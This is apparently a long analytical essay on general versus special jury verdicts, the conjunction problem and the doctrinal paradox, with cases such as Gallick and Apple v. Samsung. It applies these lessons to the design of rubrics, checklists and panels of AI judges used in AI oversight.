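| Outcome | General verdict, 22 juries | Special verdict with reasons, 27 juries |
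| --- | --- | --- |
| Not liable | 9 | 25 |
| Liable | 5 | 2 |
| Hung | 8 | Not possible |

Among the juries that reached a verdict, 9 of 14 general-verdict juries (64%) and 25 of 27 special-verdict juries (93%) found the defendant not liable. Excluding hung juries reduces the gap from 52 percentage points to 28, and even this smaller gap is uncertain. The researchers tested it and got a p-value of 0.04, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. But the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.01 to 1.13, which includes 1, the value that would mean no difference. If one more special-verdict jury had found for the plaintiff, the result would not have been significant.

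Majority voting can strengthen an existing preference, which could account for part of the remaining gap. Before deliberation, 101 jurors favoured the defendant, 70 favoured the plaintiff and 49 were unsure, so 59% of those with a view favoured the defendant. In a simple calculation where five people each have a 59% chance of favouring him, a majority does so about 67% of the time, which is still far below 93%.

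The results section of *Diverging Decisions?* reports that 47.97% of jurors in the special-form group favoured a verdict of not liable before deliberation, but its discussion section says that the same percentage had found for the plaintiff. The results section must be right, because the corresponding figure for the general-verdict group was 43.30%, and only 31.8% of all jurors favoured the plaintiff. The discussion section's version makes the special form look as if it reversed the views of nearly half the jurors.

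A separate analysis did find that jurors with the special form were more likely to switch from liable to not liable. It excluded jurors who had been unsure and those on hung juries, and it treated the rest as independent observations even though everyone on a jury shares its verdict. Only 41 juries reached a verdict, so the experiment provides much less independent evidence than the number of jurors suggests.

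Of the 27 juries with the special form, 17 rejected the plaintiff's claim at the first question, which asked whether she had proved a defamatory statement. The need to win several questions cannot explain those losses. Some juries may have doubted that the employer made the statement, while others may have misunderstood the word "defamatory". The juries' written reasons could help distinguish these explanations, and if the word was the problem, defining it in the question might have changed the result.

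### Criminal verdicts

American courts have worried that written questions would lead criminal juries to convict too often. In United States v. Spock, a case about resistance to the military draft, the trial judge gave the jury ten questions along with the general verdict. The jury convicted four of the five defendants, and an appeals court overturned the convictions. According to Nepveu, the court feared that with a series of questions "a reluctant juror may be led to vote for a conviction" that he would otherwise have resisted. Sood explains in *What's So Special About General Verdicts?* that courts also want to protect the jury's power to acquit despite the law.

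*Verdict Format on Trial* (Sood, Vanderbilt Law Review, 2026) reports two experiments on the effects of verdict form. Some participants gave only a general verdict, while others answered a sequence of questions first. Both groups made the final decision themselves, so any difference came from the questions and not from having a judge draw the conclusion.

According to the summary in *Diverging Decisions?*, people given the questions in the first experiment acquitted the defendant more often. They didn't understand the law any better, so improved understanding cannot explain the acquittals. The questions may have made people check parts of the charge that they would otherwise have skipped, or they may have made a conviction seem to require more proof than it did. The higher acquittal rate is compatible with both explanations.

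The second experiment concerned a mercy killing, in which sympathy for the defendant might lead jurors to acquit. Participants who gave a general verdict were more likely to convict him of a lesser crime than those who answered the questions, but only when he was a White or Black Christian. When he was Muslim, the verdict form made no such difference. This is hard to explain as an improvement in accuracy, because a defendant's religion has no bearing on whether he committed the crime. If the questions had simply corrected a mistake about the law, they should have had a similar effect when he was Muslim.

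Many people in the legal system expect special verdicts to help defendants. Sood surveyed more than 1,600 people, including judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and members of the public, and most of these groups on average supported special verdicts in criminal cases. Prosecutors and judges preferred general verdicts, but even they did not expect special verdicts to disadvantage defendants. These answers undermine the courts' stated reason for avoiding written questions, but they don't show that the questions make verdicts more accurate, because a lawyer who sees more acquittals under one form has no better way of knowing which defendants were guilty.

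Views about civil trials were less settled. About 65% of plaintiffs' lawyers and 59% of defence lawyers thought the side favoured by special verdicts depended on the case, while those who named a side generally expected it to be the defence. Lombardero, a legal scholar, has argued that special verdicts could favour plaintiffs, because a jury that has to answer separate questions can't reject a complicated claim all at once.

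In AI oversight, the direction of any shift may depend on what the reviewer has to establish. If a company may release a model only after a reviewer confirms every item on a safety checklist, a reviewer who doubts one item will block the release. If the reviewer instead has to confirm every element of misconduct, such as a false statement and an intention to deceive, before reporting the model, a reviewer who doubts one element will not report it. Developers who see fewer approvals after introducing a checklist should therefore not assume that their reviewers have become better at finding problems. They may still prefer the checklist if approving a dangerous model would be much worse than delaying a safe one.

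### Juries compared with judges

Trood, Spivak and Ogloff came closest to measuring accuracy in real trials. They compared how often judges and juries agreed on the verdict in 45 New Zealand trials with fact-based instructions and 41 matched Australian trials. The field study by Spivak and colleagues had the same numbers of trials. A comparison within New Zealand would have been difficult. Yvette Tinsley, one of the researchers on the wider project, said in Victoria University of Wellington's *Verdict on jury reforms* that a district court trial without such guidance would now be rare.

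Trood and colleagues expected more agreement in New Zealand, especially on guilty verdicts, but found no increase, even after adjusting for differences between the trials and the jurors. This is the best available evidence against a large gain in accuracy, but it is weak evidence for or against a modest one.

*Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) found that judges and juries agreed in just over 70% of more than 300 American trials. If agreement was about that high in both New Zealand and Australia, chance could easily produce a gap of up to 19 percentage points between groups of 45 and 41 trials. Few changes to a written form are likely to have an effect that large.

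The judge's own mistakes make improvements even harder to detect. Suppose that a judge is right with probability j, a jury is right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. Ignoring hung juries, they will agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = ja + (1 − j)(1 − a)

If a judge is right 90% of the time and a jury 80% of the time, they will agree in 74% of cases. If the jury's accuracy rises to 90%, agreement rises to 82%. A 10-point gain in accuracy therefore raises agreement by only 8 points, which is far too small a change for 86 trials to detect reliably.

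In real trials, the judge's and jury's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A convincing but dishonest witness can fool both, and they will then agree on the wrong verdict. A question trail could also increase agreement without making verdicts more accurate, because the judge writes the questions. If the judge's view of the case influences their wording or order, the jury may become more likely to share that view.

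A jury can disagree with the judge without having made a mistake. Kalven and Zeisel, who carried out the classic American study of judge-jury agreement, thought jurors' disagreement with the law could affect verdicts in cases the judge considered close. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* reports that they also concluded that misunderstanding of the evidence did not explain why juries disagreed with judges. If they were right, a form that helps jurors follow the evidence would do little to bring their verdicts closer to the judge's.

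Trood and colleagues found that fact-based instructions were associated with higher ratings of jurors' understanding, and that higher understanding predicted more agreement with the judge. This suggests that these instructions may improve verdicts by improving understanding, but by too little for the study to detect.

But the researchers did not control how well each jury understood its instructions. A simple case with strong evidence is easier to understand and also more likely to lead judge and jury to the same verdict. Adjusting for the trial's characteristics reduces this problem but can't remove every difference between easy and difficult cases. The link between understanding and agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than an increase in agreement would have been.

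### More confident, but not demonstrably more accurate

Jurors tend to like special verdict forms. Heuer and Penrod (1994), in *Trial Complexity*, collected questionnaires from judges and jurors after 75 civil and 85 criminal trials in American courts. They found that special verdict forms helped jurors more than judges' comments on the evidence, summaries of it or pattern instructions did. According to the passage Nepveu quotes, jurors with these forms felt more confident, were more satisfied that their verdict was correct, and rated the forms the most helpful procedure for handling large amounts of information.

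Heuer and Penrod randomly chose which juries could take notes and question witnesses, but as far as their summary of the design shows, they did not randomly choose which juries received special verdict forms. The judges who used the forms may have been better organised or clearer in other ways. The jurors also rated their own performance, and working through a list of questions could make them feel thorough even if they answered several wrongly.

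The second experiment in *Diverging Decisions?* also found that confidence was 0.43 standard deviations higher with the special form and reasons. The researchers suggest that the structured task required more involvement, which increased confidence. However, jurors in the two groups did not report significantly different effort. Hung juries are a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap, because the confidence measure included how far people agreed with their group's verdict, and eight of the 22 general-verdict juries had failed to reach one. In the first experiment, people decided alone, so there were no hung juries, and the form had no significant effect on confidence.

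Greater confidence would be useful if it rose mainly when people were right, because a court or developer could then send the less confident judgments for review. None of these studies shows that confidence rises in this way. If a form makes overseers more confident in correct and incorrect answers alike, they will be less likely to ask for help when they need it. Designers of oversight forms should be cautious about choosing a form because reviewers say it helps them, although such reports are often the easiest evidence to collect.

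### Transparency and review

Supporters of special verdicts can reply that they serve a purpose besides accuracy. With written answers, an appeals court can see which facts the jury accepted and which of several legal theories it relied on, which it can't learn from a general verdict of guilty. Nepveu gives the example of treason, for which the US Constitution requires either a confession in open court or two witnesses to the same act. If the prosecution alleges several acts, a court needs to know which ones the jury found proven before it can check whether two witnesses testified to any of them.

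In 2009, the European Court of Human Rights held in Taxquet v. Belgium that a jury had violated the defendant's right to a fair trial by not giving sufficient reasons for its verdict. It also criticised the questions put to the jury as vague. A larger panel of the court upheld the decision the following year, but accepted that a trial can be fair without a jury's reasons if other protections are in place.

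Spain goes further than most countries. Spanish jurors vote on each fact, record the votes, give an overall verdict and briefly explain which facts they accepted and why (Burd and Hans, 2018, *Reasoned Verdicts*). Five of the nine jurors must agree to accept a fact that favours the accused, and seven to accept one that goes against the accused. The judge then checks whether the explanation is adequate, and higher courts can reverse a verdict if its reasons are poor.

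This is a good argument for recording the answers, and it applies well to AI oversight. Suppose a non-expert approves the report on solar panels after ticking a box to confirm that the hurricane claim has a source. A specialist who later reviews the decision can check that one answer in a minute or two. If the non-expert had recorded only an overall approval, the specialist would have to read the whole report. So even if the questions didn't improve the first reviewer's judgment, they could make the final decision more accurate by helping someone else find the mistake. This works only if a specialist checks some of the answers, including those the first reviewer gave with confidence.

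The reasons people write next to their answers are less useful. Burd and Hans, who later worked on *Diverging Decisions?*, cite psychological research suggesting that people often decide first and find reasons afterwards. They conclude that requiring reasons may make verdicts more transparent while improving the decisions little or not at all, and they recommend keeping general verdicts until there is better evidence. Some reasons are also too brief to review. One Spanish jury explained its acquittal with the single word "witnesses". A specialist who wants to know whether an AI-written report deserved approval should therefore compare the reviewer's answers with the report itself, and use the stated reasons mainly as a guide to which parts to check.

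## How separate answers combine into one verdict

The rule for combining answers can change a verdict even when nobody changes an answer. In the defamation experiment, people using the special form found for the plaintiff only if they answered all four questions in her favour. This rule can go wrong because a juror can think that each element of a claim is probably true but the claim as a whole is probably false. A jury can also accept every element by majority vote while most of its members reject the claim.

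### Likely elements, unlikely claims

Suppose a plaintiff has to prove two elements, A and B. Write P(A) for the probability that A is true, and P(B given A) for the probability that B is true if A is. Then:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

If elements A and B are independent, the truth of A doesn't change the probability of B, so P(B given A) equals P(B). Irvine's University of Chicago dissertation gives an example with two independent elements that are each 60% likely. Each meets the civil standard of being more likely than not, but the probability that both are true is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. Legal scholars call this the conjunction problem.

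A claim that requires every element to be true becomes less likely as the number of elements grows. If it has k independent elements, each with probability p, its probability is p^k. For the claim to be more likely than not, each element has to be about 71% likely when there are two and 84% likely when there are four. With 101 elements, the number of items in the *DEER* rubric, each would have to be 99.3% likely.

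The elements of a real case are often related, which can make it more likely that all of them are true than if they were independent. For example, if an employer did call his maid a thief, it is more likely that she had trouble finding work. If there is a 60% chance that he called her a thief, and a 90% chance that she had trouble finding work if he did, the probability of both is 54%.

The same arithmetic applies to the share of people who give each answer. If people's answers to the four questions in the defamation experiment were independent, the share favouring the plaintiff on all of them would be:

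0.676 × 0.676 × 0.493 × 0.831 = 0.187

That is about 19%, or 13 of the 71 people with the special form. If the findings overlapped as much as possible, it would be 49.3%, the share who found malice or recklessness. It could also be zero, if everyone rejected at least one element. So we can't work out how often she won from the four rates alone.

Ten of the 27 deliberating juries that used the special form in *Diverging Decisions?* answered yes to the first question. Among those that answered the later questions, 4 of 12 favoured the plaintiff on injury, 4 of 12 on malice, and 4 of 14 on whether the statement was true. If the answers were independent, we would expect 1.2% of the juries, or about a third of one jury, to find for the plaintiff. Two did, so favourable answers seem to have clustered in the same juries, although two juries are too few to be sure.

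### Each element or the whole claim

The plaintiff with a 36% claim wins if the standard of proof applies to each element and loses if it applies to the whole claim. Irvine notes that jury instructions in some American states state the standard both ways.

Schwartz and Sober, in the *William & Mary Law Review*, argue that the problem has little practical importance. In their view, proof of each element should be treated as necessary to win, but not sufficient. Jurors can then require each element to be more likely than not, and the whole claim to be more likely than not as well. Schwartz and Sober say most jury instructions allow this reading, though their appendix lists the District of Columbia's civil instructions among those that create the problem.

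This solves the logical problem, but a special verdict form usually has no place for the second step. A judge who sees four yes-or-no answers can't tell whether a juror was 51% or 99% sure of each. In the defamation experiment, four favourable answers on the form were enough for a favourable verdict. Applying the standard to the whole claim would have required a question about the whole claim or a way for jurors to record how sure they were of each answer.

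The opposing view is that proving each element is enough. *Common Sense on Standards of Proof* argues that jurors should not multiply their beliefs about trial evidence, because those beliefs are not like betting odds. Instead, a claim is as likely as its least likely element, so two elements at 60% would make a claim at 60%. *Conjunction of Evidence and Multivalent Logic* (2014) defends a similar position using a logic in which statements can be partly true.

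The weakest-link rule may describe what courts do, but it is a poor guide to accuracy. In 100 cases with two independent elements, each true 60% of the time, the rule would let all 100 plaintiffs win, though only about 36 would deserve to. An overseer who approved AI-written plans this way, with the same odds, would be wrong about 64 times in 100. Accurate verdicts require allowing for the chance that at least one element is false.

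Courts have some protection in practice because the parties often dispute only one element. A unanimity rule also helps, because if even the most sceptical of twelve jurors thinks an element is more likely than not, the average juror is probably much surer. A single rater working through a long checklist has neither protection.

The defamation experiment also suggests that people don't multiply the probabilities of the separate elements when they give a general verdict. If they did, they would hold the plaintiff to a stricter standard than the special form sets, and she would win more often with the form, but she won less often.

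### A majority for each premise and against the conclusion

Groups face a further difficulty, which the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager identified in courts with several judges and which became known as the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, illustrate it with a claim for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and he breached it. With three jurors in place of their three judges, the votes are:

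| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Juror 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Juror 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Juror 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every juror is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Under a premise-based procedure, the group votes on each premise and derives the outcome, so the defendant is liable. Under a conclusion-based procedure, each juror reaches an overall verdict and the group votes on those, so the defendant is not liable. A special verdict decided by majority is premise-based and a general verdict is conclusion-based, so the choice of verdict form can decide the case. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) quotes Kornhauser and Sager's admission that they had "no clear understanding of how a court should proceed".

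List and Pettit give an example in which three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do it only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee accepts two of these conditions and rejects one, and each rejects a different one. Every condition therefore passes by two votes to one, so the premise-based procedure, which decides by majority vote on each condition, approves a sacrifice that all three employees oppose.

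List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can guarantee consistent answers if it accepts all consistent individual views, treats members equally, and settles each question in the same way from the votes on that question alone. A group that wants to guarantee consistency has to give up one of these features, for instance by ignoring its members' votes on the conclusion.

Unanimity avoids the paradox, because jurors who all accept every premise must all accept the conclusion. Requiring a large majority gives less protection as the number of questions grows. Spain requires seven of nine jurors to find a fact against the accused proved. If the jury finds two such facts proved, at least five jurors must have accepted both, which is still a majority. With three facts, as few as three jurors may have accepted them all.

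Nobody knows how often the doctrinal paradox occurs in real groups. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) describes its practical importance as unclear. *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2002) calculates that if people were equally likely to hold any of the four possible combinations of views on two premises, the paradox would occur in 9.4% of groups of three and 21.6% of groups of eleven. Jurors don't choose their views at random, so these figures don't predict how often the paradox occurs in real juries. List also cites a study of a 1990 California referendum on three related environmental measures, in which fewer than 6% of the voters sampled had voted for the winning result on all three.

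### Which procedure is right more often

In *Democracy and Argument*, Bovens and Rabinowicz compare the two procedures for questions that have a correct answer. In their model, n jurors judge two premises, and the claim is true only if both premises are. Each juror has the same probability p of being right about each premise. Jurors make mistakes independently of one another, and a mistake about one premise doesn't make a mistake about the other more likely.

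Take three jurors who are each right 70% of the time. The probability M that a majority is right about a given premise is:

M = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If both premises are true, premise-based voting is correct only when the majority is right about both, so its accuracy is M². If only one is true, it fails only when the majority is right about the true premise and wrong about the false one, so its accuracy is 1 − M(1 − M). If both are false, it fails only when the majority is wrong about both, so its accuracy is 1 − (1 − M)².

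For conclusion-based voting, the same formulas with p in place of M give the probability v that one juror reaches the right conclusion. The values of v are 0.49, 0.79 and 0.91. The probability that at least two of the three jurors are right is then v³ + 3v²(1 − v).

| Truth about the premises | One juror alone | Premise-based vote | Conclusion-based vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both true | 49.0% | 61.5% | 48.5% |
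| One true, one false | 79.0% | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| Both false | 91.0% | 95.3% | 97.7% |
| Average over the four possible states | 74.5% | 80.7% | 80.9% |

The average counts the middle row twice, because either premise could be the false one. The two procedures almost tie, but premise-based voting recognises more true claims and conclusion-based voting rejects more false ones. Some of those rejections are correct only by luck, since a juror who wrongly rejects the true premise and wrongly accepts the false one still reaches the right conclusion.

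A jury that rejected every claim without hearing any evidence would be right 75% of the time, because the claim is false in three of the four states. An accuracy of 81% is only six percentage points higher.

The two procedures nearly tie because the cases that divide them are almost coin tosses. With three jurors, the procedures disagree only when each premise passes by two votes to one and the dissenters are different people, as in the contract example. If a premise was initially as likely to be true as false, a 2–1 vote in its favor by jurors who are right 70% of the time makes it 70% likely. The probability that both premises are true is then 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so the doctrinal paradox here contains a conjunction problem.

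A unanimous vote for a premise would make it about 93% likely to be true, but ordinary premise-based voting treats it the same as a 2–1 vote. In *Voting Procedures for Complex Collective Decisions*, Rabinowicz and Bovens consider a version that accounts for the size of each majority. Developers who collect several ratings per item could do this easily, since they already have the counts.

Which method is more accurate also depends on how often the premises are true. If each premise is true 70% of the time, premise-based voting is right in 73.6% of cases and conclusion-based voting in 69.8%. If each is true only 30% of the time, the figures are 87.1% and 89.5%. A company that reviews mostly sound work therefore has more reason to combine answers premise by premise than one that reviews mostly faulty work.

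Premise-based voting has a clearer advantage if the reasons matter as well as the outcome. In the three-juror example, it gets both premises right 61.5% of the time, regardless of which premises are true. A majority of jurors is right about both only 48.5% of the time. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, object that this comparison is unfair because it counts a group as wrong whenever no single combination of answers has majority support. But premise-based voting still performed best when they compared it with other procedures, including one that picks the most popular combination. This advantage matters if a developer will use the individual answers to find and fix the faulty part of an AI-written plan.

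### What happens as the group grows

In *The doctrinal paradox*, Alabert and Farré (2018) give results for eleven jurors who each judge each premise correctly 70% of the time. When both premises are true, premise-based voting gives the right verdict 85.0% of the time and conclusion-based voting 47.3%. When only one premise is true, the figures are 92.8% and 98.5%. Averaged over the four combinations of true and false premises, premise-based voting is right about 92% of the time and conclusion-based voting about 86%.

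Adding jurors has made conclusion-based voting slightly worse at recognising true claims, because each juror has only a 49% chance of being right about both premises and majority voting magnifies that shortfall from 50%. List shows that the turning point is an accuracy of about 71% on each premise (the square root of 0.5). If jurors' accuracy is between 50% and that point, a large enough group will almost always reject true claims under conclusion-based voting and almost always accept them under premise-based voting. With four premises, the turning point rises to 84%.

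When the two procedures disagree, they are also no longer equally likely to be right. Suppose eleven jurors accept each premise by eight votes to three, but only five accept both, so conclusion-based voting rejects the claim. On the same assumptions as before, each premise is about 98.6% likely to be true, and there is about a 97% chance that both are.

A developer might still prefer conclusion-based voting because it rarely accepts a false claim. Alabert and Farré allow for this preference by weighting false acceptances and false rejections differently. By their figures for eleven jurors who are each 70% accurate, conclusion-based voting becomes the better choice once the false acceptance rate is weighted about 6.6 times as heavily as the false rejection rate.

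But requiring a larger majority on each premise is usually a better way to be cautious. If seven of the eleven jurors must accept each premise, the jury will approve 62% of true claims and 1.7% of claims with one false premise. Conclusion-based voting approves nearly the same share of claims with one false premise, 1.5%, but only 47% of true claims.

### When people make the same mistakes

All of these gains depend on jurors making different mistakes. If three jurors always make the same mistakes, their vote is no more accurate than one juror's, and both procedures are right 74.5% of the time on average. Partial overlap also narrows the gap between the procedures. Suppose the three jurors share a single answer on half of all questions and judge the rest independently. When both premises are true, premise-based voting is then right 55% of the time and conclusion-based voting 52%, a lead of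 three percentage points, down from 13 with fully independent jurors.

Panels of AI judges have this problem badly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven model families to label the logical relation between short texts, such as whether one contradicted the other. The correct label was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with this formula, where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors:

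effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

On one set of 1,000 items, the correlation between judges' errors (r) was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 1/r, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The panel was 72.0% accurate, and the best single model was 71.8% accurate. With independent errors, the panel would have been about 94% accurate. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of that gap, even when Kohli gave them access to the correct answers.

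If models share a blind spot on one sub-question, therefore, almost no vote among them will correct it. Having a different kind of judge answer that question is likely to help more than adding another model. On the same items, Kohli's figure for human annotators was 5.8 effective votes.

Correlation between one person's answers has a different effect. List points out that if each juror is right about one premise exactly when she is right about the other, the two procedures always agree. They also agree if each juror answers yes to everything or no to everything, and then the separate questions give the group no information that a single vote on the conclusion would miss.

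### Combining the items of a rubric

A rubric often has one rater and many items, but its designer still has to choose a combining rule. Let xᵢ be 1 if the work passes item i and 0 if it fails, and let wᵢ be that item's weight. A weighted score is:

S = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

The work passes if S reaches a chosen pass mark. Requiring the work to pass every item is the same rule with a pass mark of 100%. The designer can also have the rater answer the items and then judge the work overall, as jurors do when they give a general verdict along with answers to written questions.

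Suppose a rater checks the solar energy report against five items. The report cites a source for its efficiency claim, explains how the layers work, defines its technical terms and has a clear structure, but it cites no source for the claim that the panels can survive a Category 4 hurricane.

| Combining rule | Score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All five items required | 4 of 5 | Fail |
| Equal weights, pass mark of 75% | 4/5 = 80% | Pass |
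| Hurricane item counts double, pass mark of 75% | 4/6 = 67% | Fail |
| Final overall judgment | No formula | The rater decides |

The weighted sum lets good features make up for bad ones. That is reasonable when a very thorough report is slightly disorganised, but not when a report with clear headings invents a safety claim. Requiring a report to pass every item prevents this but makes the verdict very sensitive to rating errors. If a rater is right about each item 99% of the time and the errors are independent, a flawless report has only a 36% chance of passing all 101 items of a rubric as long as *DEER*'s. Lowering the pass mark to 90% of items would almost certainly let the flawless report pass, but it would almost certainly also pass a report with one fatal flaw.

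A sensible compromise is to require a few essential items and add up the rest. Suppose there are three essential items and a rater is right about each 95% of the time. A sound report then passes all three 86% of the time. If three independent raters decide each essential item by majority vote, this rises to 98%, and the chance of passing a report that fails one essential item falls from 4.5% to 0.7%. Voting on only these three items adds just six ratings per report.

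The designer also has to decide how finely to divide the questions. Bovens and Rabinowicz show that premise-based voting can give different results at different levels of detail. For example, a rubric might accept either a published paper or test data as support for the efficiency claim, and either a certificate or test data for the hurricane claim. One rater thinks the paper and the certificate are adequate, another accepts only the two sets of test data, and a third accepts nothing. If they vote on the four pieces of evidence separately, each is rejected two to one and the report fails. If they vote on whether each claim has adequate support, both claims pass two to one. When any of several kinds of evidence would be enough, the broader question is usually safer, because raters can agree that a claim has support while disagreeing about which evidence provides it.

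A final overall judgment lets the rater take account of an error that no item covers, or of doubts that a yes-or-no answer can't express. It also removes one incentive to answer dishonestly. Under premise-based voting, as Bovens and Rabinowicz note, someone who wants a claim to fail can vote against a premise she accepts. But nobody can tell from the completed form how a rater got from the answers to the final judgment. A rater who marks the hurricane claim as unsourced and still approves the report may know that the reader cares only about laboratory efficiency, or may have ignored the answer.

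## Inconsistent answers and how courts handle them

The best-known failure of special verdicts is that a jury's written answers sometimes contradict each other. A jury might find, for example, that a driver was not negligent and also that his negligence caused the crash. As Judge McConnell explained in *Johnson v. ABLT Trucking Co* (2005), a judge can't enter judgment on such answers without overturning one of the jury's findings, which would violate the constitutional right to a jury trial.

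### What Rule 49 allows

Rule 49 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out what a judge may do when a jury's general verdict conflicts with at least one of its answers to written questions. If the answers agree with each other, the judge may follow them instead of the verdict, send the jury back to reconsider, or order a new trial. If the answers also contradict each other, the judge has no reliable findings to follow and must either send the jury back or order a new trial.

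| Conflict | Follow the answers | Send the jury back | Order a new trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers contradict the general verdict but not each other | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Answers contradict each other, and at least one contradicts the general verdict | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Answers in a special verdict contradict each other | Rule is silent | Rule is silent | Rule is silent |

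Even in the first case, the judge cannot follow the general verdict and ignore the answers. If the jurors in the defamation case had found the employer liable but answered that his statement was true, the judge could have entered judgment for the employer but not for the maid. The usual justification is that a jury's specific findings should control its general conclusion.

Appeals courts disagree on whether a judge may send a special verdict with conflicting answers back to the jury. The Tenth Circuit, which includes Kansas, concluded that a judge has no power to do so, and that a party therefore doesn't have to object to the conflict before the jury is dismissed. The Ninth Circuit, which includes California, held in 2003 that a judge may send the verdict back if the jury is still available.

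The Tenth Circuit's approach gives lawyers who notice a conflict between answers a reason to keep quiet, because they can accept the judgment if it is favourable and ask for a new trial if it isn't. In *Johnson*, neither side objected when the trial judge asked whether there was any reason not to enter judgment, but the losing side later sought a new trial because of an alleged inconsistency. McConnell and his two colleagues followed precedent and considered the complaint, but added that they would prefer a rule requiring parties to object before the jury leaves.

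### The duty to reconcile

Before treating answers as contradictory, a judge has to look for a reading that makes them consistent. The leading case is *Gallick v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad Co* (1963), in which Justice White wrote the US Supreme Court's opinion. Gallick was a railroad foreman in Cleveland who worked near a stagnant pool containing dead rats and pigeons. An insect bit him on the leg, the bite became infected, and he eventually lost both legs. The jury answered about two dozen questions and gave no general verdict. Four of the answers caused trouble:

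| Question, in short | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| 13. Did the railroad provide a reasonably safe place to work? | Jury couldn't decide |
| 16. Was the railroad negligent? | Yes |
| 20. Did it have any reason to expect that the pool might lead to a mishap or injury? | No |
| 22. Could it have foreseen the connection between the pool, the bite and Gallick's present condition? | No |

The railroad was negligent only if it could reasonably have foreseen some harm, so answers 16 and 20 appear to contradict each other. White wrote that courts must try to harmonise answers "if it is possible under a fair reading of them", and he offered two such readings. The trial judge had distinguished an "insect bite" from an "injury", so the jurors may have thought a bite was foreseeable but an injury from it was not. Or they may have thought the railroad had no specific reason to expect trouble because nothing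 similar had happened there before, which is too narrow a view of what is foreseeable. Answer 22 was easier to explain, since a defendant who could foresee some harm is liable even if the harm is unexpectedly severe. Because the answers could be reconciled, Gallick kept his award.

Justices Stewart and Goldberg dissented. They thought question 20 was unambiguous and saw no reason to treat its answer as the mistaken one. They argued that reinterpreting answer 16 and letting the railroad win would have been just as plausible, especially as the jury couldn't agree on whether the workplace was safe. They also pointed out that the duty to reconcile answers came from cases where courts were trying to preserve a general verdict. Gallick's jury had not given one, so the dissenters wanted a new trial.

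The dissenters have the better argument if the aim is accuracy. Even if the jurors' answers can be read consistently, the jurors may not have meant them that way. The majority's approach avoids a second trial and respects the jury's authority, which are good reasons for a court to adopt it. Those reasons are weaker for a developer, who can ask a reviewer what an answer meant.

Courts apply the duty generously, and any plausible theory that fits the answers is enough to save the verdict. In *Johnson*, a truck making a U-turn had blocked an interstate highway, and a pickup driver hit it and was trapped. The jury awarded him $325,000 for future economic losses and nothing for pain. The trucking company argued that an injury that caused no pain could hardly keep him from working. McConnell replied that Kansas law lets a jury award lost earnings for pain that prevents someone from working, so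 the zero did not mean that the driver would be free of pain. An odd combination also survived in a Chicago case, where the jury found that police officers had not been negligent when they hit a cyclist but had tried to cover up their involvement.

### *Apple v. Samsung*

In August 2012, nine jurors in California had to decide whether Samsung's phones and tablets infringed patents and other design rights belonging to Apple. The *Verdict Form* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2012) had 20 pages, mostly of grids where jurors wrote Y or N for each product and each Samsung company. Samsung (2012) counted more than 500 separate answers, each of which had to be unanimous. It asked for thirty minutes to check the form before Judge Lucy Koh dismissed the jury. Apple declined to join the request.

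The review found two conflicts, described in reports that the blogger pj (2012) collected in *Jury in Apple v. Samsung Goofed, Damages Reduced*. The jury had awarded $219,694 for a tablet, the Galaxy Tab 10.1 LTE, without finding that the tablet infringed anything. For a phone, the Intercept, it had found no direct infringement of two patents but had found that Samsung's parent company induced infringement of them, and it had awarded Apple more than $2 million. Inducement here meant knowingly leading Samsung's American subsidiaries to infringe, so the parent company could have induced infringement only if the subsidiaries had infringed. *Jury Slightly Lowers Apple-Samsung Verdict After Inconsistencies Noted* reports that Koh's instructions ruled out this combination.

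Koh sent the jurors back. They replied with a note asking the court what the inconsistencies were, then reduced both awards to zero, according to eWeek's *Apple Awarded $1 Billion in Patent Infringement Damages From Samsung*. The total fell by about $2.5 million, or 0.24%, to $1,049,343,540. This made the answers consistent, but the jury could also have done that by keeping the awards and finding that the two products infringed.

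The form probably made the Intercept mistake more likely. Its question on inducement for design patents began "If you found that" a subsidiary had infringed. The jury made its mistake on the equivalent question for utility patents, which protect how a product works, and that question had no such condition. Even the design-patent question had a weakness, because jurors who had found that any product infringed could then answer it for every product in the grid. A safer instruction would have limited the inducement question to products and patents for which they had already found infringement.

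A much larger mistake came to light months later. Koh (2013), in *Order re: Damages*, compared the award for each product with the figures from Apple's damages expert. For many products, the jury had awarded exactly 40% of his estimate of Samsung's profits. It had apparently used the same formula for the Galaxy Prevail phone, awarding $57,867,383. But the Prevail infringed only utility patents, and the jury instructions had explained that the law does not allow an award of the infringer's profits for those. Apple had asked for only $8,573,370 in its own lost profits on that phone.

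Koh ordered a new trial on the Prevail damages. The jury's answers about that phone didn't contradict one another, but the award was about 23 times the sum the jury removed after the consistency check. Apple argued that Koh should consider only whether the evidence could support the final number, not how the jury had reached it. If the form had asked only for a total, she would have had little choice but to do that.

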